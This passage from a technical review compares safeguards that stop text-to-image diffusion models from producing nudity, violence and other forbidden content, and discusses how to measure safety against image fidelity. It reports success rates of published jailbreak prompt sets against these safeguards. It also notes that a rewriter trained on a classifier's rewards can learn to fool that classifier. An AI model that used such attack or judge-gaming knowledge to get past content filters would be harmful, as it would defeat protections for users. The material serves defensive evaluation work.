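The training settings had an erratic effect. With a single vector for sexual content, the share of unsafe images was 12.0% at $\lambda=0.4$, 30.5% at 0.5 and 9.0% at 0.6. With more training, it was 6.5% after 1,500 steps, 11.0% after 2,500 and 2.5% after 3,000. Nothing in the loss explains these jumps, which probably come from random variation between training runs. Developers who use the method should train several vectors with different random seeds and choose among them on held-out prompts.

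The vectors also seem less specialised than their names suggest. Yuan and colleagues later added a fifth, for self-harm.

| Vectors attached | Unsafe images from self-harm prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Self-harm only | 23.5% |
| The original four | 14.5% |
| All five | 10.3% |

The four vectors trained on other categories did better on self-harm than the one trained for it. They probably push images in a generally safer direction, which helps with harms that nobody anticipated. It also means an operator can't assume that removing the political vector, for instance, would affect only political pictures.

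### Adjusting the strength to the risk

PromptGuard applies the same vectors at the same strength to a request for nudity and a request for a bowl of grapes. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, added a *gate*, a small classifier that reads the prompt and returns a risk score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The score multiplies the learned vector $v$:

$$v' = \gamma\, v$$

Malicious prompts scored 0.99 on average and harmless ones 0.07, so the vectors act at nearly full strength on malicious prompts and hardly at all on harmless ones. An attacker who fools the gate also weakens the vectors.

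PromptSafe also learns from text, without training images. GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if it stayed close to the original meaning and produced an image that a safety checker accepted. This left 572 pairs. Preparing the data took 12 seconds and 298 kilobytes of storage, compared with 1,400 seconds and 1,096 megabytes for PromptGuard.

With no image to recover, the network starts from pure noise and predicts what to remove under different prompts. Let $\epsilon_u$ be its prediction for an unsafe prompt, $\epsilon_s$ for the safe rewrite, and $\tilde\epsilon_u$ for the unsafe prompt with the vector attached. The main loss compares distances:

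$$L_{\text{tri}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \|\tilde\epsilon_u - \epsilon_s\|^2 - \|\tilde\epsilon_u - \epsilon_u\|^2 + M\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero once the new prediction is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by at least $M$. If $M$ is 0.5 and the squared distances to the safe and unsafe predictions are 0.5 and 0.6, the loss is 0.4 and training continues. If they are 0.2 and 0.9, the loss is zero and this pair no longer affects the vector. PromptGuard's loss has no such stopping point, because it keeps falling as the network gets worse at the unsafe image.

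A second loss keeps the vector from changing safe prompts. It attaches the vector to the safe rewrite and measures how much the prediction moves:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \|\tilde\epsilon_s - \epsilon_s\|^2, \qquad L = \lambda L_{\text{tri}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{keep}}$$

Jing and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 2.36% for their system, compared with 6.22% for PromptGuard when they ran both themselves. PromptGuard's own paper reports a slightly lower rate of 5.84%, but it used different tests, so that figure can't be compared directly with the 2.36%.

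| Result in the *PromptSafe* test | PromptGuard | PromptSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Violent | 6.47% | 0.99% |
| Political | 10.95% | 4.48% |
| Disturbing | 5.47% | 1.99% |
| Average unsafe rate | 6.22% | 2.36% |
| CLIP score on harmless prompts | 25.75 | 26.30 |

The percentages fit a test of 201 images per category, which would mean that, out of 804 images, 50 were unsafe for PromptGuard and 19 for PromptSafe. The difference is real for this set of prompts and this judge, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the new training method.

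The gate mainly preserves fidelity. When the researchers applied the four vectors to every prompt at full strength, the CLIP score fell from 26.34 to 22.55. They also found more unsafe images without the gate, but this may be due to chance, since the gate leaves the vectors almost unchanged for malicious prompts.

### Batch size when the guidance is numerical

In gradient descent, the training program calculates a gradient for each example in a batch and averages them. A larger batch makes the average less noisy, and the average takes up the same space however many examples the batch contains. Unlike in the ORES loop, no language model has to read the batch, so the long, contradictory lists of problems that spoiled large batches in the text experiments can't arise.

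Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, tested the effect of batch size on image safety, although their method changes the weights of the text encoder instead of adding a vector. If $\tau$ is the original encoder and $\tau'$ the new one, training minimises

$$\underset{\text{safe prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ d_1\bigl(\tau'(p), \tau(p)\bigr)\;-\;\lambda\ \underset{\text{unsafe prompts}}{\text{mean}}\ d_2\bigl(\tau'(p), \tau(p)\bigr)$$

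The first distance, $d_1$, is the straight-line distance, so the embeddings of safe prompts should stay where they were. The second, $d_2$, is greatest when an unsafe prompt's new embedding is at right angles to its old one. The training set had 30,000 safe prompts and 30,000 unsafe ones.

As the batch grew, the removal of nudity improved and then levelled off, while the distortion of harmless images fell and then rose. Hu and colleagues say they expected no specific pattern and conclude only that the batch size should be within an appropriate range.

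The batch-size test may also have changed the amount of training. At the default setting of 32 examples per batch and five passes through the data, the encoder receives about 4,700 updates. If the number of passes stayed the same, doubling the batch would halve the number of updates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of less noise in each update from that of less training overall. Keeping the number of updates fixed would test batch size alone.

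With its default settings, SafeText removed at least 98% of the exposed body parts that a nudity detector had found in the original images. It changed harmless images less than half as much as six other methods did, by a standard measure of visual difference. However, its training loss moves unsafe prompts away from their old meaning without specifying a new one, so a user who asks for naked bathers may get a picture with no bathers.

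### Correcting each step: Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues published Safe Latent Diffusion in 2022, and later methods still build on it. Besides the two usual predictions, the network makes a third at each step, for a text $n$ that lists the forbidden concepts. The sampler then subtracts a correction $\gamma_t$ inside the usual classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing) - \gamma_t\bigr]$$

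The correction has a fresh part and a part carried over from earlier steps:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t,n) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\bigr] + m\,\nu_t$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the running average of past corrections, which keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old value at each step, and $m$ sets how much of this average the sampler adds.

The strength $\mu_t$ has a separate value for each element of the latent. It is zero where the prompt's prediction exceeds the forbidden text's prediction by at least a set threshold, and elsewhere it depends on the difference between the two predictions. This lets the sampler correct one part of the picture and leave another alone.

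This momentum term can keep correcting the picture for a while after the forbidden concept has gone. Suppose $\beta=0.7$, $m=0.5$, and the fresh part equals 1 at every step. The total correction is 1 at the first step, 1.15 at the second and about 1.28 at the third, and it approaches 2. If the fresh part drops to zero once the total is near 2, the correction is about 1 at the next step and shrinks by 15% per step after that.

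The method can also leave the first few steps uncorrected to preserve the composition, for the same reason as the ORES switch.

Safe Latent Diffusion does poorly against attack prompts. When Choi and colleagues tested one set of these prompts, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 85% of the time. The rate was 91% with the method's "strong" setting and fell only to 79% with its "max" setting.

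### Estimating how much of the concept is present

Concept Removal Guidance, the 2026 method from Choi and colleagues, corrects a step only when there is enough evidence that the forbidden concept is present. The evidence comes from the generator's own predictions:

$$e_t = \|\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\|^2 - \|\epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,n)\|^2$$

This number is positive when the prediction for the user's prompt is closer to the prediction for the forbidden concept than to the one for the empty prompt. The sampler combines the current evidence with the evidence from earlier steps:

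$$E_t = \frac{k}{2}\,e_t + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{earlier } j}\kappa_j\, e_j$$

The constant $k$ sets the weight of the current step. The prediction at that step also gives a preview of the clean image. The weights $\kappa_j$ come from the noise schedule, and $T$ is the number of steps. For earlier steps, the sampler uses the corrected predictions from those steps.

If $E_t$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$, the sampler changes nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the estimate down to $\tau$. With $\Delta_t = \epsilon(x_t,n) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$, that change is

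$$\tilde\epsilon_t = \epsilon(x_t,c) - \omega_t\,\Delta_t, \qquad \omega_t = \frac{E_t - \tau}{k\,\|\Delta_t\|^2}$$

Suppose, for example, that a prediction contains two numbers instead of thousands, and only the first relates to nudity. Let the prediction be $(0,0)$ for the empty prompt, $(2,0)$ for "nudity" and $(1.5,\,1)$ for the user's prompt. The squared distance from the user's prediction is 3.25 to the empty prompt's and 1.25 to that of "nudity", so $e_t = 2$. With $k=1$, $\tau=0$ and no earlier steps, $E_t=1$ and $\omega_t = 1/4$. The corrected prediction is $(1,\,1)$, which is equally far from the other two. The second number, which stands for the rest of the picture, hasn't changed.

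If the user's prediction had been $(0.5,\,1)$, the evidence would have been $-2$, and the sampler would have left the prediction unchanged. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply $\omega_t$ by a constant greater than 1, which pushes the estimate below the threshold and protects better.

An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, sets the strength of its correction using the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The odds are 9 at $p=0.90$ and 99 at $p=0.99$, so a small error in the estimate can change the correction elevenfold. In Concept Removal Guidance, the correction grows only in proportion to the excess evidence.

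The table gives attack success rates for nudity on prompts from three published attacks. The last column, FID, measures how much images for harmless captions differ from the unprotected generator's, so lower is better.

| Generator and safeguard | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, none | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
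| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, none | 67.5% | 54.2% | 48.6% | – |
| Fixed negative prompt | 13.9% | 20.4% | 9.0% | 35.8 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 13.2% | 18.3% | 2.4% | 34.1 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 6.0% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 35.5 |

On the older generator, the method improved both safety and fidelity by a wide margin. On Stable Diffusion 3, it was still the safest or tied for safest, but its fidelity was about the same as with a fixed negative prompt. Leaving harmless pictures alone should have helped fidelity there too, and the paper's main results don't explain why it didn't.

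Violence was harder to suppress than nudity. The method reduced the attack success rate on three sets of violent prompts from 96–99% to 25–30%. Violence varies more in appearance than nudity, and the negative prompt, "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", covers only part of it.

The researchers also tried to suppress Van Gogh's style. Thirty people looked at the images and chose the artist from five names. They picked Van Gogh for 84% of the unprotected images and 26% of the corrected ones. Random guessing would give 20%, so little of the style remained. Recognition of the other four artists stayed at about 80%.

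Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the words the operator chooses for the forbidden concept. It estimates the presence of what the generator has learned to associate with those words, which may differ from what the operator considers harmful.

### Learning when to correct

*SafeGuide*, also from 2026, replaces the evidence formula with a policy network trained by reinforcement learning. The paper argues that the risk rises and falls during generation, at different times for different prompts. The correction therefore follows a bell-shaped curve over the denoising steps, and the network chooses its timing and strength from the prompt's meaning and the phase of generation. The researchers report that the method outperforms existing guidance methods.

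A bell shape works well for a forbidden object that appears at one stage, such as a weapon that forms after the figure holding it, but less well for a concept present at every step. The training also needs a reward, so if the judge fails to detect some harmful content, the policy may fail to prevent it. Concept Removal Guidance, by contrast, needs no training.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes an add-on for existing safeguards. At each step, the add-on compares the direction that would remove the unsafe content with the direction that preserves the rest of the request. If they overlap too much, the add-on makes no extra correction. Otherwise it chooses between a direct correction and a more cautious one.

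Adding the learned guidance to Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the attack success rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 88.1% to 16.9%. With SAFREE, a safeguard that removes the harmful component from the prompt's embeddings, the rate was 16.7%. Disabling any one of the method's five parts eliminated between half and three-quarters of the gain with SAFREE, so an operator can't expect most of the benefit from the simplest part alone.

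### When suppressing one harm increases another

Operators usually forbid several things at once. Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Collides* that listing all the forbidden concepts in one negative prompt can seriously weaken the protection. They ran Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 with 500 sexual prompts, changing only the list of forbidden concepts.

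| Forbidden concepts in the guidance | Harmful images, SD 1.5 | Harmful images, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 50.2% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 18.2% |

Guidance against hate made sexual images slightly more common on the older generator. Steering the sampler away from the direction of one concept can move it towards another.

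This effect is small and inconsistent. It disappeared on Stable Diffusion 3, and on the older generator it shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers used a longer, more detailed list of words for hate.

Combining categories causes a much larger loss of strength, and this happened on both generators. The list of seven categories produces a single direction, in which the separate directions partly cancel out. Sexual content is only one of the seven, so the combined direction does little to suppress it. On the older generator, using all seven categories produced harmful images at 15 times the rate of using the right category alone.

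The remedy is to apply one category at a time. At each step, the sampler compares the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of each harm category $h_i$:

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{g_i\cdot g_p}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_i = \epsilon(x_t,h_i) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing), \quad g_p = \epsilon(x_t,c) - \epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$$

The method picks the category with the highest value and applies Safe Latent Diffusion against that category alone. The choice can change from one step to the next. On four sets of harmful prompts, this reduced the share of harmful images from 12.7% to 10.2%, from 25.2% to 9.8%, from 15.7% to 9.8% and from 7.1% to 3.9%. Image quality hardly changed.

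Xiang and colleagues also had GPT-4o choose the category once, from the prompt. This worked nearly as well on two of the three test sets. On the third, it did worse than ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion, and 20.1% of its images were harmful. They attribute this to ambiguous prompts and to the category being fixed once chosen.

Choosing among seven categories requires nine predictions per step: one for each category, one for the prompt and one for the empty prompt. A picture that is both sexual and violent gets only one of the two corrections at each step.

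This problem may affect soft prompts less. Yuan and colleagues found that their four vectors together usually worked better than the matching vector alone. The vectors enter the text encoder as separate tokens, so the generator can respond to each one, whereas a combined negative prompt produces a single correction. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly on this point.

### Choosing among the three

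| | Prompt switch | Soft prompt | Safety guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Control over the prompt at each step | Gradients for training, then access to the text encoder's input | Control over the predictions at each step |
| Added computing per image | One call to a language model | Almost none | Usually one more prediction per step |
| What a person can read | The rewritten prompt | Nothing | The list of forbidden concepts and the strength at each step |
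| Moving to a new generator | Find a new switch point | Usually train new vectors | Adjust the strength and thresholds |

The reported running times exaggerate how much safety guidance slows image generation. Safe Latent Diffusion should take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary generation because it makes three predictions per step instead of two. Yuan and colleagues measured 6.70 seconds per image compared with 1.38 for the unprotected generator, and Jing and colleagues measured 2.26 compared with 0.58. Most of the excess probably comes from older software. With modern code, the slowdown can be modest. For example, the add-on in *Decoupled Safety Control* increased SAFREE's time from 4.94 to 5.10 seconds.

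Soft prompts take the least computing to run but are the hardest to inspect. A reviewer can read a rewriter's output and see that it changed a request for a war photograph into one for a picnic, but can detect the same mistake in a soft prompt's learned vector only by generating many images with and without it. Safety guidance falls between the two in ease of inspection, because the operator can log its strength at each step and see which harmless requests triggered a correction.

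Vectors trained on one generator work well on another only if both use the same text encoder. The vectors that Jing and colleagues trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 still worked on version 1.5 but were less effective on version 2 and the larger SDXL. The training method worked on all four versions of Stable Diffusion that they tried, so an operator who changes generators can retrain the vectors on the same data.

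The evidence of transfer is better for guidance, since both Concept Removal Guidance and Decoupled Safety Control worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. But that model dates from 2024, and many newer generators take only a few steps, with one prediction at each. Guidance that needs three predictions per step would triple their computation and have only a few chances to correct the image. For these generators, a rewrite that applies from the first step, perhaps with a soft prompt trained for the generator's encoder, is more practical.

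## Measuring safety and image fidelity together

An operator choosing among these methods, or setting the strength of one, has to measure both how often the forbidden concept still appears and how much the safeguard changes the rest of the picture. Each of the usual measures can improve for the wrong reason, so the operator also needs to know what each one leaves out.

### Safety measures

To calculate an avoidance rate, a tester generates $n$ images and has a judge look for the forbidden concept in each. If $y_i$ is 1 when the judge finds it in image $i$ and 0 otherwise, then

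$$\text{avoidance rate} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

This rate covers only the concept the tester asks about. If a safeguard against nudity makes the generator draw the bathers clothed but covered in blood, the image still counts as a success.

The *inappropriate-image rate* is the share of images that a judge flags under a fixed list of harms. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* uses this measure, with Q16 and NudeNet as the judges. This measure would probably detect the blood, but it can't detect a concept outside the list, such as SpongeBob or an umbrella. The paper also reports Q16's average confidence, which can improve when the rate doesn't. For a generator with a negative prompt, going from one round of revision to three lowered the average confidence from 0.068 to 0.052, while the inappropriate-image rate stayed at 10%.

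Some papers count a refusal as a safe result. *InGuard* does this in its "safety rate", so a system that refused every request would score 100%. Refusals therefore need a separate column.

### Fidelity measures

*Pixel error* compares two images point by point. One image comes from the unprotected generator and the other from the safeguarded system, with the same prompt and random seed. For images $x$ and $y$ of width $W$ and height $H$ with $C$ colour channels, the mean squared error is

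$$\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.01, and most people would barely notice the change. Replacing a face that fills 1% of the picture, with every pixel in that area changing by 0.5, gives an error of only 0.0025.

*LPIPS* (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares features instead of pixels. A neural network processes both images, and the measure adds up the differences between its internal features $f^l$ at several layers:

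$$\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\|\,w_l\odot\bigl(f^l_{hw}(x)-f^l_{hw}(y)\bigr)\bigr\|^2$$

The weights $w_l$ come from human judgements of which images look alike, and a lower LPIPS score means the images are more similar. LPIPS is less sensitive than pixel error to small shifts and changes in brightness, but it doesn't distinguish changes the operator wanted from unwanted ones.

The inequality from Lee and colleagues shows that images generated from unsafe prompts must change to some degree. If a prompt always produced nudity, a pixel error of zero means the safeguard failed. Harmless prompts require no change, so pixel error and LPIPS are easiest to interpret on them.

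*FID* (Fréchet inception distance) compares two whole sets of images. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the tester calculates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of each set:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the means are equal but the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, FID is 1, so it can detect a loss of variety. But a system that shuffled its images among users would have an FID of zero against the original set, so FID can't detect whether each user got the right picture.

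The second set of images also varies from paper to paper. Choi and colleagues compared their results with the unprotected generator's own images. Lee and colleagues reported an FID of 32.34 for the unprotected generator, so their comparison set must be something else, presumably photographs. The two papers' scores therefore can't be compared.

The *CLIP score* is the cosine of the angle between the CLIP model's embeddings of an image and a text, usually multiplied by 100. A safeguard that preserves more than another by FID can preserve less by CLIP score, as these results from Lee and colleagues for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and harmless COCO captions show.

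| Safeguard | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| ESD, which edits the model's weights | 34.41 | 27.21 |
| POSI | 34.26 | 28.49 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 36.29 | 32.21 |

ESD and POSI harmed image fidelity less than Safe Latent Diffusion did when measured by FID, but far more when measured by CLIP score. They probably still produced plausible images, but ones that didn't show what the prompts described.

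A small percentage fall in CLIP score can also understate the loss of fidelity, because an image unrelated to its caption still scores well above zero. Zhang and colleagues contrast a 37.3% relative reduction in attack success with a 4.7% relative fall in CLIP score when they applied DiSCO to every harmless caption. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score fell from 26.5 to 25.1. If an unrelated image scored 15, that would be 12% of the way from the original score to the score of a completely wrong picture. In normal use DiSCO leaves unflagged images alone, so most harmless requests would lose nothing.

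The CLIP score is most misleading when it compares the image with the unsafe prompt. For "naked bathers on a beach", a successfully repaired image scores lower than a picture of naked bathers. The fall in IPR's BLIP scores over successive rounds may have the same cause, at least partly, because BLIP also compared the images with the user's original prompt.

A better method is to write down the permitted part of each request before the test, here "bathers on a beach", and score the image against that. Some prompts have no permitted part, so the tester should count them separately and leave them out of the fidelity average.

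### A cautionary example: the ORES similarity score

Ni and colleagues combined safety and fidelity in a single score. They compared each safeguarded image with the one generated from the user's original prompt and rated their similarity between 0 and 1. If the safeguarded image still contained the forbidden concept, they replaced the rating with 0.5. They said they did this to avoid extreme values for methods that seldom succeed, since a method that changes nothing produces nearly identical images.

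The replacement makes the average hard to read, but it's possible to undo it. If $a$ is the avoidance rate, $S$ the reported score and $m$ the average similarity of the successful images alone, then

$$S = a\,m + 0.5\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{S - 0.5\,(1-a)}{a}$$

For the negative prompt and the full method, this gives

$$m_{\text{neg}} = \frac{0.555 - 0.5\times 0.602}{0.398} = 0.638, \qquad m_{\text{full}} = \frac{0.593 - 0.5\times 0.144}{0.856} = 0.609$$

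| Method | Avoidance rate, BLIP-2 | Reported similarity | Similarity of successful images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | 2.3% | 0.504 | 0.67 |
| Negative prompt | 39.8% | 0.555 | 0.64 |
| Hand-written instruction | 61.1% | 0.576 | 0.62 |
| Full method | 85.6% | 0.593 | 0.61 |
| Full method, no switch of prompts | 84.7% | 0.507 | 0.51 |
| Learning without history | 31.5% | 0.539 | 0.62 |
| Learning from one example at a time | 75.5% | 0.584 | 0.61 |

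The full method has the higher reported similarity because it succeeds more often. Its successful images are, if anything, slightly less similar to the originals than those from the negative prompt. The ranking also depends on the arbitrary similarity score of 0.5 given to failures. With any value above about 0.58, the negative prompt would have scored higher.

The negative prompt may seem to change images less only because it succeeded on fewer than half as many, probably the easier ones, where a small change was enough. A fair comparison would use only the prompts and seeds on which both methods succeeded. The volunteers' similarity scores, which also count each failure as 0.5, reverse the order, with 0.59 for the negative prompt and 0.61 for the full method. The two methods' successful images are probably about equally faithful.

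The prompt switch is the only component that clearly affects fidelity. Every version that used it has a corrected similarity between 0.60 and 0.64, apart from the two baselines that don't rewrite prompts and so don't need it. Without the switch, the volunteers gave the full method an overall similarity of 0.431, compared with 0.494 for the word blacklist, even though the full method removed the concept from 88% of images and the blacklist did almost nothing.

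Ni and colleagues also ran the loop once with no history and once with a single example per update (the last two rows of the table). Both changes lowered the avoidance rate, so the evidence for using history and batches to learn an instruction doesn't come only from text tasks. But the result without history is 51 points below the unrevised first draft, which scored 82.4%. One very bad revision could cause a drop that large, and the paper reports no repeated learning runs to show whether it did.

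Anyone reusing the score should also check the code, because the paper's description and formula disagree. The text describes a mean squared error, rescaled so that identical images score 1, but the formula is an average absolute difference, which would give identical images a score of 0.

### How often judges are wrong

The ORES results allow a rough estimate of BLIP-2's errors. For the negative prompt, BLIP-2 found no forbidden concept in 39.8% of images, while the volunteers found none in 50.2%. If both judged the same images, BLIP-2 flagged at least 21% of the images that the volunteers considered clean, or at least 10.4% of all images. The same calculation gives a false-alarm rate of at least 4% for the full method. The true rates could be higher, because any concepts that BLIP-2 missed would offset its false alarms in these totals.

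People also disagree about whether some images are safe, and no automatic judge can match all of them on those images. Three annotators labelled 562 images for Zhang and colleagues as safe, unsafe or uncertain. All three gave the same definite answer for 413 images, or 73%. Excluding the 52 images that anyone marked uncertain, two annotators chosen at random still disagreed 12.7% of the time.

Published error rates for the image judges are harder to find. Zhang and colleagues give none for NudeNet. *InGuard* reports false-alarm rates of 8.0% and 13.1% for two general-purpose classifiers, but both classify prompts rather than images.

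A tester can measure the errors by having people label a sample of the images. Let $s$ be the share of truly forbidden images that the judge flags, $f$ the share of clean images that it flags, and $p$ the true rate of forbidden images. The judge will flag a share $q$ of all images:

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, and one safeguard has 8% of its images flagged while another has 6%. The corrected rates are 3.5% and 1.2%, so the second safeguard lets through only a third as many forbidden images, although its flagged rate is just a quarter lower. When a safeguard works well, most of the flags are false alarms, and a slight error in $f$ can reverse the comparison.

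The sample should include images from both the safeguarded and the unprotected system, because safeguards produce unusual pictures, such as half-dressed bathers in oddly placed towels. A judge may assess these less accurately than ordinary nudity.

### Using the same judge twice

A rewriter trained with rewards from a classifier can learn to produce images that the classifier wrongly accepts. Testing with the same classifier then counts those images as successes.

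*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* used Q16 to train its rewriter, then used Q16 and NudeNet to measure its main results. The researchers justify the choice by noting that both judges are widely used. Three rounds of iterative prompt refinement cut the share of inappropriate images by 73% according to Q16 and NudeNet. An independent check with the Multi-Headed Safety Classifier showed a smaller cut of 56%, from 25% to 11%.

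The comparison with POSI is less certain. For sexual prompts, Q16 and NudeNet flagged 26% of POSI's images and 22% of those from one round of IPR, but MHSC flagged fewer from POSI (19%) than from IPR (27%). On a separate set of prompts, made by putting risky phrases into fixed sentences, MHSC flagged 20% of IPR's images and 26% of POSI's. The reuse of Q16 alone can't explain these differences, because POSI also trained with it.

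The DiSCO experiments used NudeNet both to select images for repair and to score the repairs. If NudeNet misses a naked figure, DiSCO never repairs the image and the results count it as safe, which makes the final attack success rate look lower than it is. If NudeNet flags a harmless image, almost any new image will pass and the results count a successful repair, which makes the repair look more useful than it was.

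Zhang and colleagues answer part of this objection. People labelled the safe and unsafe images that guide the search, so the search doesn't optimise NudeNet's score. Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts from seven categories of harm on four protected generators, using Q16 to flag harmful images. The average share of flagged images fell from 9.8–35.6% to 3.1–18.4%. If they also used Q16 to choose which images to repair, which seems likely because NudeNet can't detect hate or illegal activity, the selection problem remains. Having people label a modest sample of final images, without knowing which system made them, would resolve it.

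Measuring safety with two classifiers is useful partly because their results can conflict. Zhang and colleagues applied an attack called APT, which adds text to a prompt to elicit nudity, to 931 sexual prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the attack raised the share of images flagged by NudeNet from 24.5% to 38.5% but lowered the share flagged by Q16 from 22.0% to 13.4%. The two shares moved in opposite directions on all eight systems tested. A tester using only Q16 would have concluded that the attack made the images safer. With DiSCO added, both shares fell on every system, which is better evidence for the method than either classifier's result alone.

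### Harmless requests near the boundary

Most tests of whether a safeguard changes harmless images use captions of everyday photographs. These tests are easy to pass because a subject such as a cat on a sofa is unlike any forbidden concept. Mistakes are more likely with a surgeon at work, a classical statue or a cartoon character who resembles a protected one.

Suppose 90% of a service's harmless requests are plain and 10% are borderline, and a safeguard spoils 0.5% of the plain ones and 30% of the borderline ones. Overall it spoils

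$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 3.45\%$$

Borderline requests account for 87% of the damage, and a test on photograph captions would have reported a rate of 0.5%.

*InGuard* introduces the RevGen Safety Benchmark, whose 10,000 test prompts come from real images. A model describes each image as a prompt, in English and Chinese, and a language model rewrites some prompts to add cartoon characters. Labels grade pornography and gore from 0 to 5 instead of just safe or unsafe. The harmless prompts include unprotected characters, lookalikes, and companions of the protected characters, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star.

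The paper's *benign disturbance rate* measures needless change. It is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks or changes in meaning, where a request counts as harmless if both its prompt and the image generated without protection are harmless. A model that reads images judges whether the meaning has changed.

On the generator HunyuanImage-2.1, the Alibaba system and conventional filters applied before and after generation both achieved a safety rate of 97.90%. The safety rate alone would not show that the filters disturbed 9.33% of harmless requests, while the Alibaba system disturbed 3.51%.

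The disturbance rate leaves out an important group of prompts, those that look risky but produce harmless images. If the benchmark labels a request for a crime-novel cover risky, and the system ruins an image that would have been acceptable, the rate doesn't count the loss. The benchmark's makers also trained their classifiers on prompts produced the same way as the benchmark's. They didn't split prompts from the same source image between the two sets, but the results may still be better than an operator would get with real users' requests.

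### Comparing systems at several strengths

As the paper acknowledges, the RevGen test compared two complete systems rather than classifiers at matched thresholds. The systems used different thresholds for blocking a prompt, so some of the difference in disturbance could come from stricter settings in the conventional filters. To check this, a tester would run each system at several strengths and plot safety against fidelity as a *trade-off curve*.

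The IPR experiments contain enough data for two short curves. Each extra round of revision acts as a stronger setting.

| Rounds | Small model: inappropriate images | Small model: BLIP match | Larger model: inappropriate images | Larger model: BLIP match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.233 | 19% | 0.245 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.219 | 17% | 0.240 |
| 3 | 13% | 0.212 | 16% | 0.239 |

The third row alone doesn't show which model is better, because the small model is safer and the larger one is more faithful. The curves allow a comparison at equal safety. At 16% inappropriate images, the larger model has a match of 0.239, while the small model has about 0.224, estimated from a straight line between its first two points. The larger model is therefore the better choice for an operator who can accept 16%. Only the small model reached 13%, so an operator with a stricter limit would have to use it or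 find another setting for the larger one.

Comparing two systems at similar safety levels also reduces the problem with scoring images against unsafe prompts, because neither system scores much higher for removing less forbidden content.

Most safeguards have a setting that a tester can vary in this way. The setting is the tolerated risk $\tau$ in SPOT, the strength of the correction in safety guidance, and the step at which the prompt changes in ORES. Ni and colleagues show one picture, of a man in a forest, with the prompt changed at ten different steps, but give avoidance rates for only two.

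### Seeds and confidence intervals

The avoidance rate of 85.6% for the full ORES method corresponds to 428 successes in 500 images. If the images were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.856 \times 0.144}{500}} = 0.0157$$

and the 95% confidence interval would run 1.96 standard errors either way, from 82.5% to 88.7%.

But the five images from each of the 100 prompts aren't independent. When each prompt has $k$ images and $\rho$ is the correlation between images from the same prompt, the standard error grows by a factor of

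$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The paper doesn't give $\rho$. If it is 0.5, the factor is $\sqrt 3$, the standard error is 0.0272, and the interval runs from 80.3% to 90.9%. If all five seeds always gave the same result, the interval would run from 78.7% to 92.5%. A tester who has the individual results can skip the formula by calculating the avoidance rate for each prompt, taking the standard deviation of those 100 rates and dividing it by $\sqrt{100}$. Adding prompts narrows the interval more reliably than adding seeds.

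Some of the other published percentages can't come from 500 images. Any result out of 500 is a multiple of 0.2%, but 84.7% and 61.1% are not, so it is unclear how many images they are based on. Papers should report the image counts along with the percentages.

This kind of interval covers only variation from the choice of prompts and seeds, not judge error or differences between training runs. If the method learns an instruction, a vector or a rewriter, the tester should repeat the training at least three times and report every result.

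### A reporting template

The tester fills in the table below once for the unprotected generator and once for each of at least three guidance strengths, using the same prompts and seeds each time.

| | Unsafe prompts | Borderline harmless prompts | Ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
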